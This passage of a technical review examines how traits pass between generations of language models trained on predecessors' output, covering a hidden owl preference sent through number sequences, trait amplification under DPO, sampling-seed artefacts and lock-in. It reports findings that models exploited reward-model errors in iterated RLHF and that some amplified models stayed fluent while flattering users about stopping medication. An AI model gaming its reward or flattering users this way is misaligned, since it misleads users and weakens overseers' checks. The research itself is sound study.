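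Simpler measures moved in one direction. The share of regular forms among a set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and German and Turkish also became more regular. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, whereas "went" mostly survived until the tenth. The least common quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. These differences fit the formula for forgetting, since a learner sees many more examples of common forms and relies less on its prior for them. Reducing the passages to 5,000 per generation also sped up the changes, as the formula predicts.

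The filter in the last row of the table kept the passages that a larger LLaMA-2 model scored highest. The model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover information from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from using less data. Filtering with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, worked nearly as well. Experiments with Mistral gave similar results. Under task-based filtering, its score peaked at 0.48 and ended at 0.47.

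Filtering adds selection to the chain. It also adds outside information, because the judge's preferences affect every generation. The result therefore shows that outside judgement can keep a property stable even when every learner's prior would shift it.

### An owl preference passed through numbers

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student through number sequences. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a single preference through ten generations of this process. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on 90 answers that named the owl. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter removed every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original assistant on the remaining outputs, then had it continue more sequences to train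 the next fresh copy. They ran three such chains.

Each model answered 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and its preference was measured as the share of answers that named the owl. The teachers named the owl every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers, averaged over the three chains, and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original assistant never named the owl in 300 answers.

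The first step differs from the others because its teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers. After that step, the preference fell by an average of about 10% per generation, a rate that would halve it in a little over six generations. But the decline slowed, with each generation keeping about 86% of the previous one's preference between generations 1 and 5, and about 93% between generations 5 and 10.

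Vo and colleagues also measured the trait inside the models. Fine-tuning on owls shifts a model's internal activations. For each chain, they averaged this shift over the other two chains' teachers to get a direction, so that the chain's own teacher didn't influence the direction used to measure it. They then measured how far each later model had moved from the original assistant in that direction. In the middle and later layers, the tenth generation kept about 0.58 of its teacher's shift, although it named owls only about a fifth as often.

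Some of that 0.58 may not be a preference for owls. In another chain, the preference never reached the first student, yet the later models still moved 15% to 18% as far as their teacher in the measured direction. A chain whose first model had no special training stayed close to zero.

The two measures diverged further when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which they had used to train every generation. Without it, the tenth-generation models named the owl in none of 180 answers, and the first generation did so twice. The teachers still named it 80% of the time. The internal shift in the tenth generation shrank to about 30% of its value with the default prompt, but remained positive on every question.

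Vo and colleagues then added the internal shift of each tenth-generation model, measured with the default prompt, to the activations of the original assistant. The assistant now named owls in 19% of its answers even without a system prompt. So the tenth-generation models had kept something that could produce the preference, and someone who tested them only without the system prompt would have missed it.

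The chains are not a random sample. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight always named the owl, but the share of their number outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose one of the three seeds in advance and the other two because many of their outputs passed. In the chain where the preference disappeared at the first step, the teacher answered mostly in words, which left little data for its student. The decline was therefore measured in chains where the trait had already survived the first step.

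Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the preference would disappear. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the owl rates, one that falls to zero and one that levels off at 23%. The second fits slightly better, but the two differ by only about three percentage points at generation 10. By generation 30, the rate would be about 3% on the first curve and 23% on the second. For the internal measure, they fitted a curve that falls by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. If that pattern continued, the models would still have 0.45 of the teacher's shift at generation 100.

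A real floor would be hard to explain with the standard model, because an assistant that never named an owl in 300 answers should have a prior mean near zero. But the model also assumes that each generation has the same amount of data and forgets at a constant rate, and either of those assumptions could be wrong rather than the fixed prior.

### Traits that usually persist or fade

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether traits grow stronger when models train on their predecessors' output. They tested seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness, cynicism about people, and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Unlike the number sequences, the training text openly expressed the traits. In the main supervised experiments, every generation restarted from the same model and learned to imitate the previous generation's text.

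Another model scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in any generation from the fourth on was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model. Most traits persisted or decayed.

The exceptions depended on small details. Superstitious optimism about luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and later models from 30 or 40, but it almost disappeared by the sixth generation when the first model learned from 26. Larger samples gave steadier results. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and it lasted for at least 20 generations in some longer chains.

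The standard model predicts both patterns, because larger samples reduce drift and also slow the return to the prior mean. Stability over twenty generations is therefore compatible with slow forgetting.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents to imitate, at a small scale, pretraining on internet text. They tested three traits in four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Only 12 of 270 trials led to amplification. In the clearest examples, it appeared with 30 documents per generation but not with 50. Some of these cases persisted when the learning rate or batch size changed, so they were somewhat less fragile than the cases with chat answers.

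Repeating the chat experiments with new random seeds usually did not reproduce the growth. Among restart chains, amplification recurred in 27 of 140 attempts that reused the same first model, and 20 of these 27 involved hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the first model, amplification recurred in one of 140 attempts.

That last figure may exaggerate how fragile amplification is. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 starting examples raised the first model's score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold. A retrained model could therefore fail to acquire the trait at all, leaving later generations nothing to amplify. Still, the results give little reason to expect a trait to grow reliably through this kind of imitation.

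The traits that did grow usually damaged the text. Answers about luck turned into strings of emojis, and models that became more hopeless repeated apologies. Developers would notice such failures before releasing a model. But some models that became more flattering remained fluent while praising plans such as stopping medication, so developers can't always detect amplification by looking for poor writing.

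### When a reused random seed causes the collapse

Some of the fastest changes in such experiments come from the software that generates the text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced a rapid loss of variety to vLLM, a program for running language models. For each possible next token, vLLM draws a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It then divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the largest result. With fresh draws, this selects every token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

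A researcher can set a random seed, a number that makes the draws reproducible. If a whole batch of prompts gets the same seed, vLLM uses the same draws at each position in every answer. A token with probability p and draw x then appears at that position in roughly this share of the answers:

exp[−x(1 − p)/p]

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 in every answer and a draw of 0.05 (about one draw in twenty is that low). The token then appears in about 64% of the answers instead of 10%. If fine-tuning on those answers raises its probability to 0.3 and the same draw returns in the next generation, it appears in 89%. If this repeats over generations, the same phrase can end up in nearly every answer.

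Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing a seed within a batch from the effect of reusing it across generations. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on 2,100 texts from the previous one. The table shows the fraction of unique four-word sequences after three generations. This fraction started at about 0.98 with a shared seed and nearly 1 with separate seeds.

| Seeds within a generation | Seeds across generations | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
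|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Reused | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared | New | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate | Reused | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate | New | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and reusing a seed caused the rapid collapse. Five other models also lost much of their variety with a shared, reused seed but kept it with separate, new seeds. The effect did not appear when Liu and Han lowered the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1.0 to 0.7.

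The theorem assumes that each learner produces data with fresh randomness. If every generation reuses the same random seed, the same sampling error recurs and pushes the chain in the same direction each time, much as a prior would. An experimenter could therefore mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of the model's prior. Running chains with different seeds would help to distinguish them, because the phrases favoured by the sampling error depend on the seed.

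Training also builds the error into the weights, so correcting the sampling only at the end would not have fully undone its effects. When Liu and Han sampled from the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model with separate seeds, most of its variety returned, but the dominant phrase still opened 46% of its texts.

Liu and Han found the same pattern of seeds in one published experiment on model collapse, which used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In the data from one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not establish how much this affected the experiment's conclusions, and they did not check which other published collapses had the same cause.

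Restart chains can change even when seeds are not reused. With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, in line with the gradual accumulation of errors that theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, but their texts remained different from one another, so counting repeated phrases alone would not have revealed the problem.

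### Small comparisons with carried-over weights

Liu and Han also ran one carry-over chain, using StableLM-2-1.6B with separate seeds. From the second generation on, they fine-tuned the previous model instead of the base. After three generations, the fraction of unique four-word sequences was 0.998, compared with 0.999 in the restart chain. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 132 in both. Neither measure changed much in the carry-over chain by generation 5.

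In this experiment, carrying over the weights did not speed up the loss of variety. The experiment provides little evidence about whether inheritance preserves a trait, because Liu and Han did not implant one and the restart chain lost almost no variety. The experiment was also limited to a single chain of one small model.

Roe and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, using hopelessness as the trait. In repeated runs from the same first model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 restart chains and 16 of 30 carry-over chains. When they retrained the first model, hopelessness grew in none of the 30 attempts with either design. They also trained one model continually on its own documents and saw no clear amplification, but hopelessness grew reliably when they combined carried-over weights with preference training.

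The supervised results agree with the worked model on one point, that full inheritance keeps the average trait from returning to the anchor but does not push it upwards. They do not give an estimate of w, because the comparison with hopelessness counted how often the trait grew, not how quickly it faded.

### What a shared starting model hides

When researchers implant a trait by fine-tuning, each restart removes it from the weights, and the next model can recover it only from the data. A real successor that starts from its predecessor's weights already has the trait, so the trait may last much longer than it does in a restart chain.

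Vo and colleagues used the same starting model throughout their chains. Starting a successor from new random weights instead would block much of the transfer through numbers, so the chains can overstate how long a preference would last in that case. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how long the same preference would survive a series of separately pretrained models.

These experiments also use far less data than real development does. Even the 50,000 passages per generation in Guo and colleagues' experiments are tiny beside the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, and many of Roe and colleagues' chains used fewer than 100 examples. A half-life measured in one of these experiments therefore does not transfer directly to a developer's models.

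Another problem is that the shared starting model may have learned from earlier models. Vo and colleagues note that training data increasingly include model-written text. Some of Roe and colleagues' experiments restart from Qwen3, which Alibaba pretrained partly on data written by Qwen2.5 models. Restarting removes what the models learned during the experiment, but not whatever Qwen3 learned from its predecessors.

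The theorem still applies, so the chain converges to the starting model's prior, but that prior may include traits inherited from an earlier model. Such a trait would stay fixed in the prior, and the chain would keep returning to it. The experimenter would see a stable bias in the starting model but could not tell from the chain alone whether it came from an earlier model. Finding out would require comparing two starting models whose pretraining data differed only in whether it included the earlier model's text.

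## Experiments in which weights pass from one generation to the next

The closest test of whether inherited weights matter comes from Roe and colleagues, who ran the same chain of preference training in two ways. In one, each cycle began from the model produced by the previous cycle, and traits grew reliably. In the other, each cycle began from the original model, and traits mostly did not grow.

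### Preference training with and without restarts

Developers use preference training to push a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. The version in this experiment, direct preference optimisation (DPO), works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It also needs a reference model, a frozen copy that stays the same while the other model trains. For each pair, DPO measures how far the model has moved from the reference towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

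m = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the reference model's probability for it. The loss is −log σ(βm), where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training raises m, but more weakly as βm grows. With a large β, a small move away from the reference is enough to make the loss small, so β controls how close the model stays to the reference.

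Roe and colleagues had in mind users who keep preferring the newest model's answers and a developer who keeps updating the model on those preferences. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs in which the chosen answer showed a trait and the rejected answer came from the original model. In every later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. Each of these cycles used 40 to 160 pairs, β between 0.025 and 0.4, and one pass of low-rank fine-tuning.

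When each cycle started from the previous model, superstition about luck and the mystical "bliss" tone grew from cycle to cycle, in some runs until the answers were extreme. Cynicism about people grew moderately. Misalignment, which the researchers introduced through examples of risky financial advice, barely grew. How much the traits grew depended on β, the learning rate and the batch size, but growth appeared across a wide range of settings, unlike the fragile cases in the supervised chains.

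It also appeared when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model. In the early cycles, consecutive models had nearly the same trait scores, but their answers evidently differed enough to give the training a direction.

When each cycle restarted from the original model, the luck and cynicism traits stayed at roughly the same level. Roe and colleagues tried to strengthen them with learning rates up to 30 times higher and up to 600 pairs per cycle. This worked only when they combined a constant learning rate with the larger dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. The highest learning rates mostly made the models incoherent.

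GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and models whose trait grew usually kept high coherence scores. Coherence fell sharply in three of the luck runs, all with many pairs and a low β. More subtly, sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle, and "bliss" answers turned into strings of brief reassurances. The number of plausible continuations at each step rose along with the trait, so the models weren't settling on one stock answer. That number dropped only in the three runs that lost coherence. Roe and colleagues consider this the most concerning of their settings, because a model can become more biased while still appearing to work.

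### What differed between the two chains

The chains differed in their reference models as well as their starting weights, because each cycle in both chains used the model it started from as the reference. The loss therefore measured distance from the predecessor in one chain and from the original in the other. The experiment shows that changing the weights and the reference together makes a trait grow, but it can't show which of the two is responsible.

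Two further differences between the chains build up over time. The latest model in each chain writes the chosen answers, so once one chain shows more of the trait, its training data do too. By the fifth cycle, the carry-over model has had five rounds of training, while the restarted model has had only one. The cleanest comparison is at the second cycle, when the same first model writes the chosen answers for both chains.

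Carrying weights over does not seem to be enough by itself to make traits grow, since they did not grow reliably in the supervised chains with inherited weights. Preference training adds a consistent push in one direction, and the reference model determines where each push starts.

### The reference model as a prior

In an idealised version of this training, the reference model is a prior in a fairly exact sense. Suppose training maximises the average reward of the model's answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain as much reward as it adds in penalty. This makes log(π/π_ref) equal to r/β plus a constant, so the best model gives each answer y the probability

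π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out, this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula both for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on checking whether an answer is correct. The reward term need not be the probability of any actual data, so this is Bayes' rule in form only. DPO aims at the same optimum, using pairs of answers instead of an explicit reward.

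Suppose the original model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, or odds of 1:9, and the reward favours the trait just enough that each cycle produces a model with twice the odds of its reference model. If every cycle uses the original model as its reference, every cycle ends at 2:9, or 18%. If each cycle uses the previous model instead, the odds rise to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and so on. The trait appears in 78% of answers after five cycles and 99% after ten.

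After k cycles with a moving reference, the model's probabilities are the original's multiplied by exp(kr/β) and rescaled. A single cycle with a penalty of β/k would give the same result, so five cycles at β = 0.1 have the effect of one at β = 0.02. The penalties at each step understate the total change because they are measured from the latest model rather than the original. In the example, the model at 78% has a KL divergence of 1.29 from the original, but the divergences of the five steps add up to only 0.24.

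Some developers want this effect. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) recommends resetting the reference after each training stage, so that the penalty returns to zero and the model can keep learning from harder examples. But resetting the reference can also let errors accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences bias a model, using that model as the next reference carries the bias into the next cycle's objective.

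In Bayesian terms, a chain with a moving reference counts the reward as new evidence in every cycle. That is reasonable if each cycle brings independent information about what users want. If each cycle only repeats the same preference, the chain counts it repeatedly, as the successors in the worked model did with their predecessor's evidence. In that model, the repetition fixed the trait without changing its average, but a reward that always favours the trait also raises the average.

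### When the reward changes too

The calculation keeps the reward constant, but the experiment did not. The chosen answers came from a model that was itself changing, so the advantage DPO gave the trait changed too. An extension of the calculation, which is not in Roe and colleagues' paper, shows how this could affect the two chains.

With unlimited pairs, DPO's loss is lowest when log(π/π_ref) equals 1/β times the log of the ratio of the latest model's probability for an answer to the original's, plus a constant. If the latest model's odds of showing the trait are twice the original's, one fully trained cycle at β = 0.1 would multiply the reference's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even a restarted model would jump from 10% to 99%. The restarted models showed no such jump, presumably because their training stopped far short of the optimum, as expected after one pass over a few dozen pairs.

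Suppose instead that each cycle adds only a fraction g of the latest model's lead over the original, measured in doublings of the odds. In the restart chain, each model's lead is then g times its predecessor's. In the carry-over chain, it is (1 + g) times its predecessor's, because the new model starts with the old lead and adds to it. The table compares the two chains for g = 0.5 and a first model with a lead of one doubling.

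| Cycle | Constant reward, restart | Constant reward, carry-over | Changing reward, restart | Changing reward, carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 18% | 47% | 12% | 35% |
| 5 | 18% | 78% | 10% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 99% | 10% | over 99% |

When g is between 0 and 1, the trait fades in the restart chain and grows in the carry-over chain, which fits most of what Roe and colleagues saw. When g is above 1, the trait grows in the restart chain too. The single exception had more pairs and a learning rate that stayed high, both of which should increase g and may explain the growth there. But the rule predicts that such growth would continue, and it soon stopped.

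### Starting points in repeated rounds of human feedback

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared starting points for training in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model then trains to score well on it. Language models often learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so their scores rise while the quality of their answers does not. Iterated RLHF is meant to correct this by collecting preferences on the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and then training the language model again.

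The experiment ran for four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stood in for human raters. Each round started from the original fine-tuned model, the latest model, or a blend of weights. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited how far the model could improve. With the other starting points, models often failed to recover from exploiting the reward model in early rounds, even though the reward models tended to improve over the rounds.

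This is some evidence that inherited weights can preserve a fault after the feedback that caused it has improved. But the reference model also complicates this result, because the KL penalty in the blended runs measured distance from the blended starting model.

The blend combines the weights from the start and end of the last round. If a round changes the weights by Δ and the newer weights make up a share η of the blend, the next starting point moves by ηΔ, and nothing pulls it back towards the original. Blending therefore slows the accumulation of changes, but unlike an inheritance weight w below 1 in the worked model, it provides no fixed anchor.

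### Carrying weights over in ordinary language modelling

Ordinary next-token training has no reference model, so it avoids this complication. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this way for five generations. Each generation started from its predecessor's weights and trained only on about five million tokens of text that the predecessor had written. A control chain also carried its weights over but trained on fresh slices of the Pile, the public text collection that Guo and colleagues also used.

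By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Pythia's perplexity was roughly 2.8 times the original model's, a larger ratio because further training on real text had raised the control's perplexity from 23 to about 30. Gemma's control improved with further training.

Gupte and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features. An autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the activations of later generations steadily less accurately. In Gemma, it continued to work well on an early layer and did worst on a late one. Training the autoencoder further on each new generation removed most of the added error.

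In Pythia, however, this did not fully restore the usefulness of individual features. A classifier limited to one or a few features still did worse than in the control chain, while one that used all of them did about as well, so the information was still there but spread across more features.

Even when each model in a chain starts with a copy of all its predecessor's weights, later models can drift from the first in both what they predict and how they represent text. A detector built for one model's activations may therefore gradually stop working on its successors, and a researcher following a trait through the chain could mistake this for the trait disappearing.

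The experiment measures the effect of replacing real text with synthetic text. It cannot isolate the effect of inherited weights, because both chains passed weights from one generation to the next. A chain that returned to the original weights might have deteriorated more slowly or just as fast. Gupte and colleagues trained each chain only once. They caution against comparing the sizes of the effects in the two models, since low-precision arithmetic may have rounded some of Gemma's smallest updates to zero.

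An early error does not necessarily become permanent when weights are inherited, at least if training continues to include real data. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) analysed chains in which each generation starts from the previous checkpoint and trains on the original real data plus some synthetic data. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data. If the model can match the real distribution exactly, λ is below one half, and the chain starts close enough to the best weights, their bound on the starting error is multiplied by λ/(1 − λ) each generation. With a quarter as much synthetic data as real data, the bound falls to a third of its previous value each generation. Some error from finite data and imperfect training still remains.

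The theorem assumes that each generation trains until it reaches an optimum near its starting point. The inherited weights then matter only because they determine which optimum is nearby. Training a successor only briefly could leave much more of the predecessor in place. The theorem also doesn't guarantee stability with more synthetic data. In the accompanying experiments, a model that generates human movements collapsed within 50 generations. Correcting its output with a physics simulator prevented the collapse, even with equal amounts of synthetic and real data.

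### A reset student that matches its teacher

There is also direct evidence that data alone can sometimes pass on everything a model inherits. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write solutions to math problems and then trained it on all of them, right or wrong. The updated model wrote the next batch, and so on.

Pure imitation of this kind would not move the model in any particular direction on average, so Li and colleagues initially sampled the solutions at a low temperature, which makes a model pick its likely choices more often than its own probabilities imply. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, the probability of the more likely of two options rises from 90% to 97.5%. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks reached 55.0 with this schedule, compared with 44.6 when the temperature stayed at 1 throughout.

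After 300 rounds, they froze the trained model and used it to teach a student that started from the original weights. The table shows the share of single attempts that solved problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark.

| Student's starting weights | Source of the training solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The student itself, updated every round | 65.0% |
| Original | Trained model, frozen | 64.9% |
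| Original | Original model, frozen | 40.7% |

The reset student matched the model that had carried its weights through all the rounds. Its advantage of about 24 points over the student taught by the original model therefore passed almost entirely through text. In another run, a student that kept the trained weights and continued to learn from the frozen trained model reached 66.0%, slightly more than the reset student, but it had also trained for longer.

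This is compatible with the preference-training result because the two kinds of training have different optima. In ordinary fine-tuning, the ideal student reproduces the teacher's distribution whatever its starting weights, so enough data can remove their influence. Under a KL penalty, the optimum depends on the reference however much data there is. More preference pairs make the reward estimate more precise, but they don't reduce the reference's influence, which depends on β. The moving reference could therefore explain more of Roe and colleagues' result than the inherited weights do, though neither experiment tests this.

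It is uncertain how far the reset result extends to other traits. The student and teacher shared a base model, which is the most favourable case for transfer. The trained model's advantage was also visible in the text. At a temperature of 0.3, 49% of its solutions were correct and 95% ended in a usable answer, compared with 37% and 81% for the original model. A preference that rarely affects the training text might survive a reset much less well. The experiment also covers only one handover, and small losses could add up over several.

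A result like this is of little use for estimating w. The formula from the worked model divides by 1 − f₀, the share of a trait that a restart loses, and when that share is close to zero, inheritance has almost nothing to preserve. The two scores here differ by 0.1 percentage points, so a one-point error in either would be ten times the difference. Estimating w requires a trait that a restarted chain noticeably loses.

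### An early comparison of restarting and continuing

Researchers compared restarting training with continuing from the previous round's weights before they were interested in inherited traits. In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model to criticise and improve its own answers, then to learn from the improved versions over several rounds. They tested which training schedule gave the best results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

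The starting model solved 24.49% of the problems. Restarting and training on the data from all rounds together gave 27.67%. Continuing from existing weights gave 27.22% with the data from all rounds mixed, but only 24.87% when the model saw each round's data in turn. Mixing the data therefore added 2.35 points, about five times the 0.45 points gained by restarting instead of continuing with mixed data. The smaller gain is only about five problems on a test of roughly a thousand.

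Lu and colleagues restarted the model in their main experiments and attribute the last schedule's weak result to the lack of mixed data. The comparison is weak evidence about inheritance itself, because the restarted model learned from more than its immediate predecessor. It is also unclear how many rounds the comparison covers, since the restart score is identical to the one they report elsewhere after a single round.

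### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of the weights and the reference, researchers could vary them independently. DPO allows this because it needs only the reference model's probabilities for the two answers in each pair. Four chains would train on exactly the same pairs in every cycle. If those pairs also stayed the same from one cycle to the next, the reward would be constant, and the earlier calculation would give these predictions for fully trained models:

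| Starting weights | Reference model | Trait after five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 18% |
| Previous model | Original | 18% |
| Original | Previous model | 78% |
| Previous model | Previous model | 78% |

Roe and colleagues ran versions of the experiments in the first and last rows. In the second row, growth stops at 18% under the calculation, so any further growth would suggest that inherited weights have an effect of their own. In the third row, the last model has to go from 10% to 78% in a single cycle. If it falls short of the model in the fourth row, the difference measures how much the head start in the weights helps.

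Comparing the chains after a fixed number of training steps would mix the effect of the reference with the speed of training. When a model starts from its reference, m is zero and the loss pushes at half its maximum strength. If the model instead starts with m at 10 relative to an older reference, and β is 0.1, the push is only 27% of the maximum. It would be better to follow each chain until the trait stops changing within a cycle.

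Measuring the effect of the data requires a second set of chains, in which each model writes the chosen answers for its successor. The difference from the first set would show how much growth comes from feedback through the data. Another restart chain should train on the pairs from all cycles so far, to match a carry-over model's total training. Without it, the effect of inheriting weights could not be separated from the effect of training for longer.

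Estimating w would still require the pair of ordinary fine-tuning chains described with the worked model, which have no reference model to complicate the comparison. Researchers would have to measure both whether a trait grows in these chains and how fast it fades. Every design would need several independently trained first models, because retraining the first model changed the outcome in Roe and colleagues' supervised chains. Each sampled answer should also have its own random seed, to avoid the artefact that Liu and Han found.

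## Whether inheritance leads to lock-in, and what counteracts it

In the experiments so far, a preference for owls faded slowly when every generation restarted from the same model, and superstition about luck grew under preference training with inherited weights. Neither experiment tried to train the trait out again, so neither result establishes lock-in.

### Four meanings of lock-in

The word covers at least four different things, and each needs its own measurement.

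| Meaning | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Slow decay | The share of a trait that survives each generation when nobody intervenes, compared with a chain that never had the trait |
| Growth | The change in the trait from one generation to the next under the same training, over several independent runs |
| Loss of alternatives | How many different answers the model still gives over many samples, and whether lost ones ever return |
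| Resistance to correction | How much corrective training it takes to remove the trait, and whether the trait comes back afterwards |

A trait that decays slowly can still be easy to remove, as two chains from the worked model show. In both, each successor inherits all of its predecessor's prior mean, so the average trait stays at 0.9 without intervention. If the prior is always worth ten observations, replacing one generation's training data with 90 examples that never show the trait lowers the expected trait to 0.09. If each model instead passes on its whole posterior, the tenth successor's posterior is worth 910 observations, and the same 90 examples then lower the expected trait only to 0.82.

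Alternatives can also disappear while the trait stays the same. A model might recommend one brand in 60% of its answers for ten generations while the number of brands in the other 40% falls from twenty to one. How much a trait has grown also doesn't tell us how hard it is to remove, since one round of training with the preferences reversed might undo a trait that took five rounds to build up.

Lock-in in the full sense needs both persistence and resistance to correction. Most of the evidence for it measures something else.

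### When users become part of the chain

A model can influence its successor through its users. They adopt some of its opinions, and developers then train the next model on what those users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop with one AI adviser and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity.

Each user keeps making private observations. The adviser combines the users' beliefs, and the users then add the adviser's belief to their own as if it were independent evidence. But it partly consists of what they told the adviser earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each user's stated confidence, λ₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's, and N − 1 the number of users. One trip from the users to the adviser and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

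(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this product is at most 1, the private observations make everyone's estimate converge on the truth. Above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the evidence from new observations grows only linearly, so the group becomes certain of a value that reflects its early errors. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in both directions reach the threshold, and weights of 0.2 make the recycled confidence quadruple on each round trip. Larger groups reach the threshold at lower weights, although Qiu and colleagues expect people to discount each opinion more as the group grows.

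They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano playing users and another copy playing the adviser. On all four topics, taken from an online debating forum, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This is weak evidence about people because the users and the adviser were all the same model with fixed weights. The group may instead have moved towards the model's own prior, as the convergence theorem would predict. The simulation also introduced no new evidence about the topics, so it didn't test whether such evidence could correct the final beliefs.

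The researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three switches to a new model version. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

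Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know what caused the declines. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but they measure the loss of alternatives, which may be reversible.

### What repeated selection leaves behind

Developers and users also decide which of a model's outputs are kept. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) treats this as two filters. The developer selects outputs to train the next model on, then the public selects which of that model's outputs to keep and share, and these feed into later training data. In both filters, the chance that one output is chosen over another depends on how much more the selector likes it.

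Take a filter that compares two outputs at a time. Let a share p of all outputs be of a preferred type that beats the other type three times in four. After filtering, the share is

p × [p + 1.5 (1 − p)]

A type that starts at 50% reaches 63% after one round, 95% after five and 99.8% after ten. When the developer and the public agree on what is best, both filters favor it, and Falahati and colleagues prove that everything else disappears exponentially fast. When their preferences overlap only partly, only what both rate highest survives. When nothing satisfies both, the developer determines what the public can choose from, because the developer filters first.

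Their result also implies that a founder's influence survives only where the selectors are indifferent. The probabilities of two outputs that the selectors like equally change by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. In the long run, the model's output distribution is the founder's distribution restricted to the outputs that both selectors rate highest. With finite samples, drift would eventually change those ratios, but in no particular direction.

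A further theorem shows that when selectors' preferences differ, no process of this kind can keep the content that only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence, and end in the same place whatever the starting distribution, all at once. But the theory assumes that preferences never change, that each model reproduces its filtered data exactly, and that the original human data shrink to a negligible share. The last assumption rules out the most obvious counterforce. The accompanying test with GPT-2 covered only the length of responses. When both selectors wanted four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. This confirms that selection works, but it doesn't show that the founder's other habits last.

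Alternatives can disappear without anyone selecting against them. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes translation systems that rendered the English word "president" as the masculine French *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. Under repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished from the output. A model that had learned the general rule for French plurals might still produce the word, since the rule would give it some prior probability. No general rule would predict an irregular form, so if one vanished, a successor trained only on its predecessor's text could not relearn it.

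### Political bias in repeatedly trained GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked political leaning through ten generations of a model, with each new generation starting from the previous one's weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model continue passages from the articles, trained it further on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning, although only a third of the training articles were. The share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

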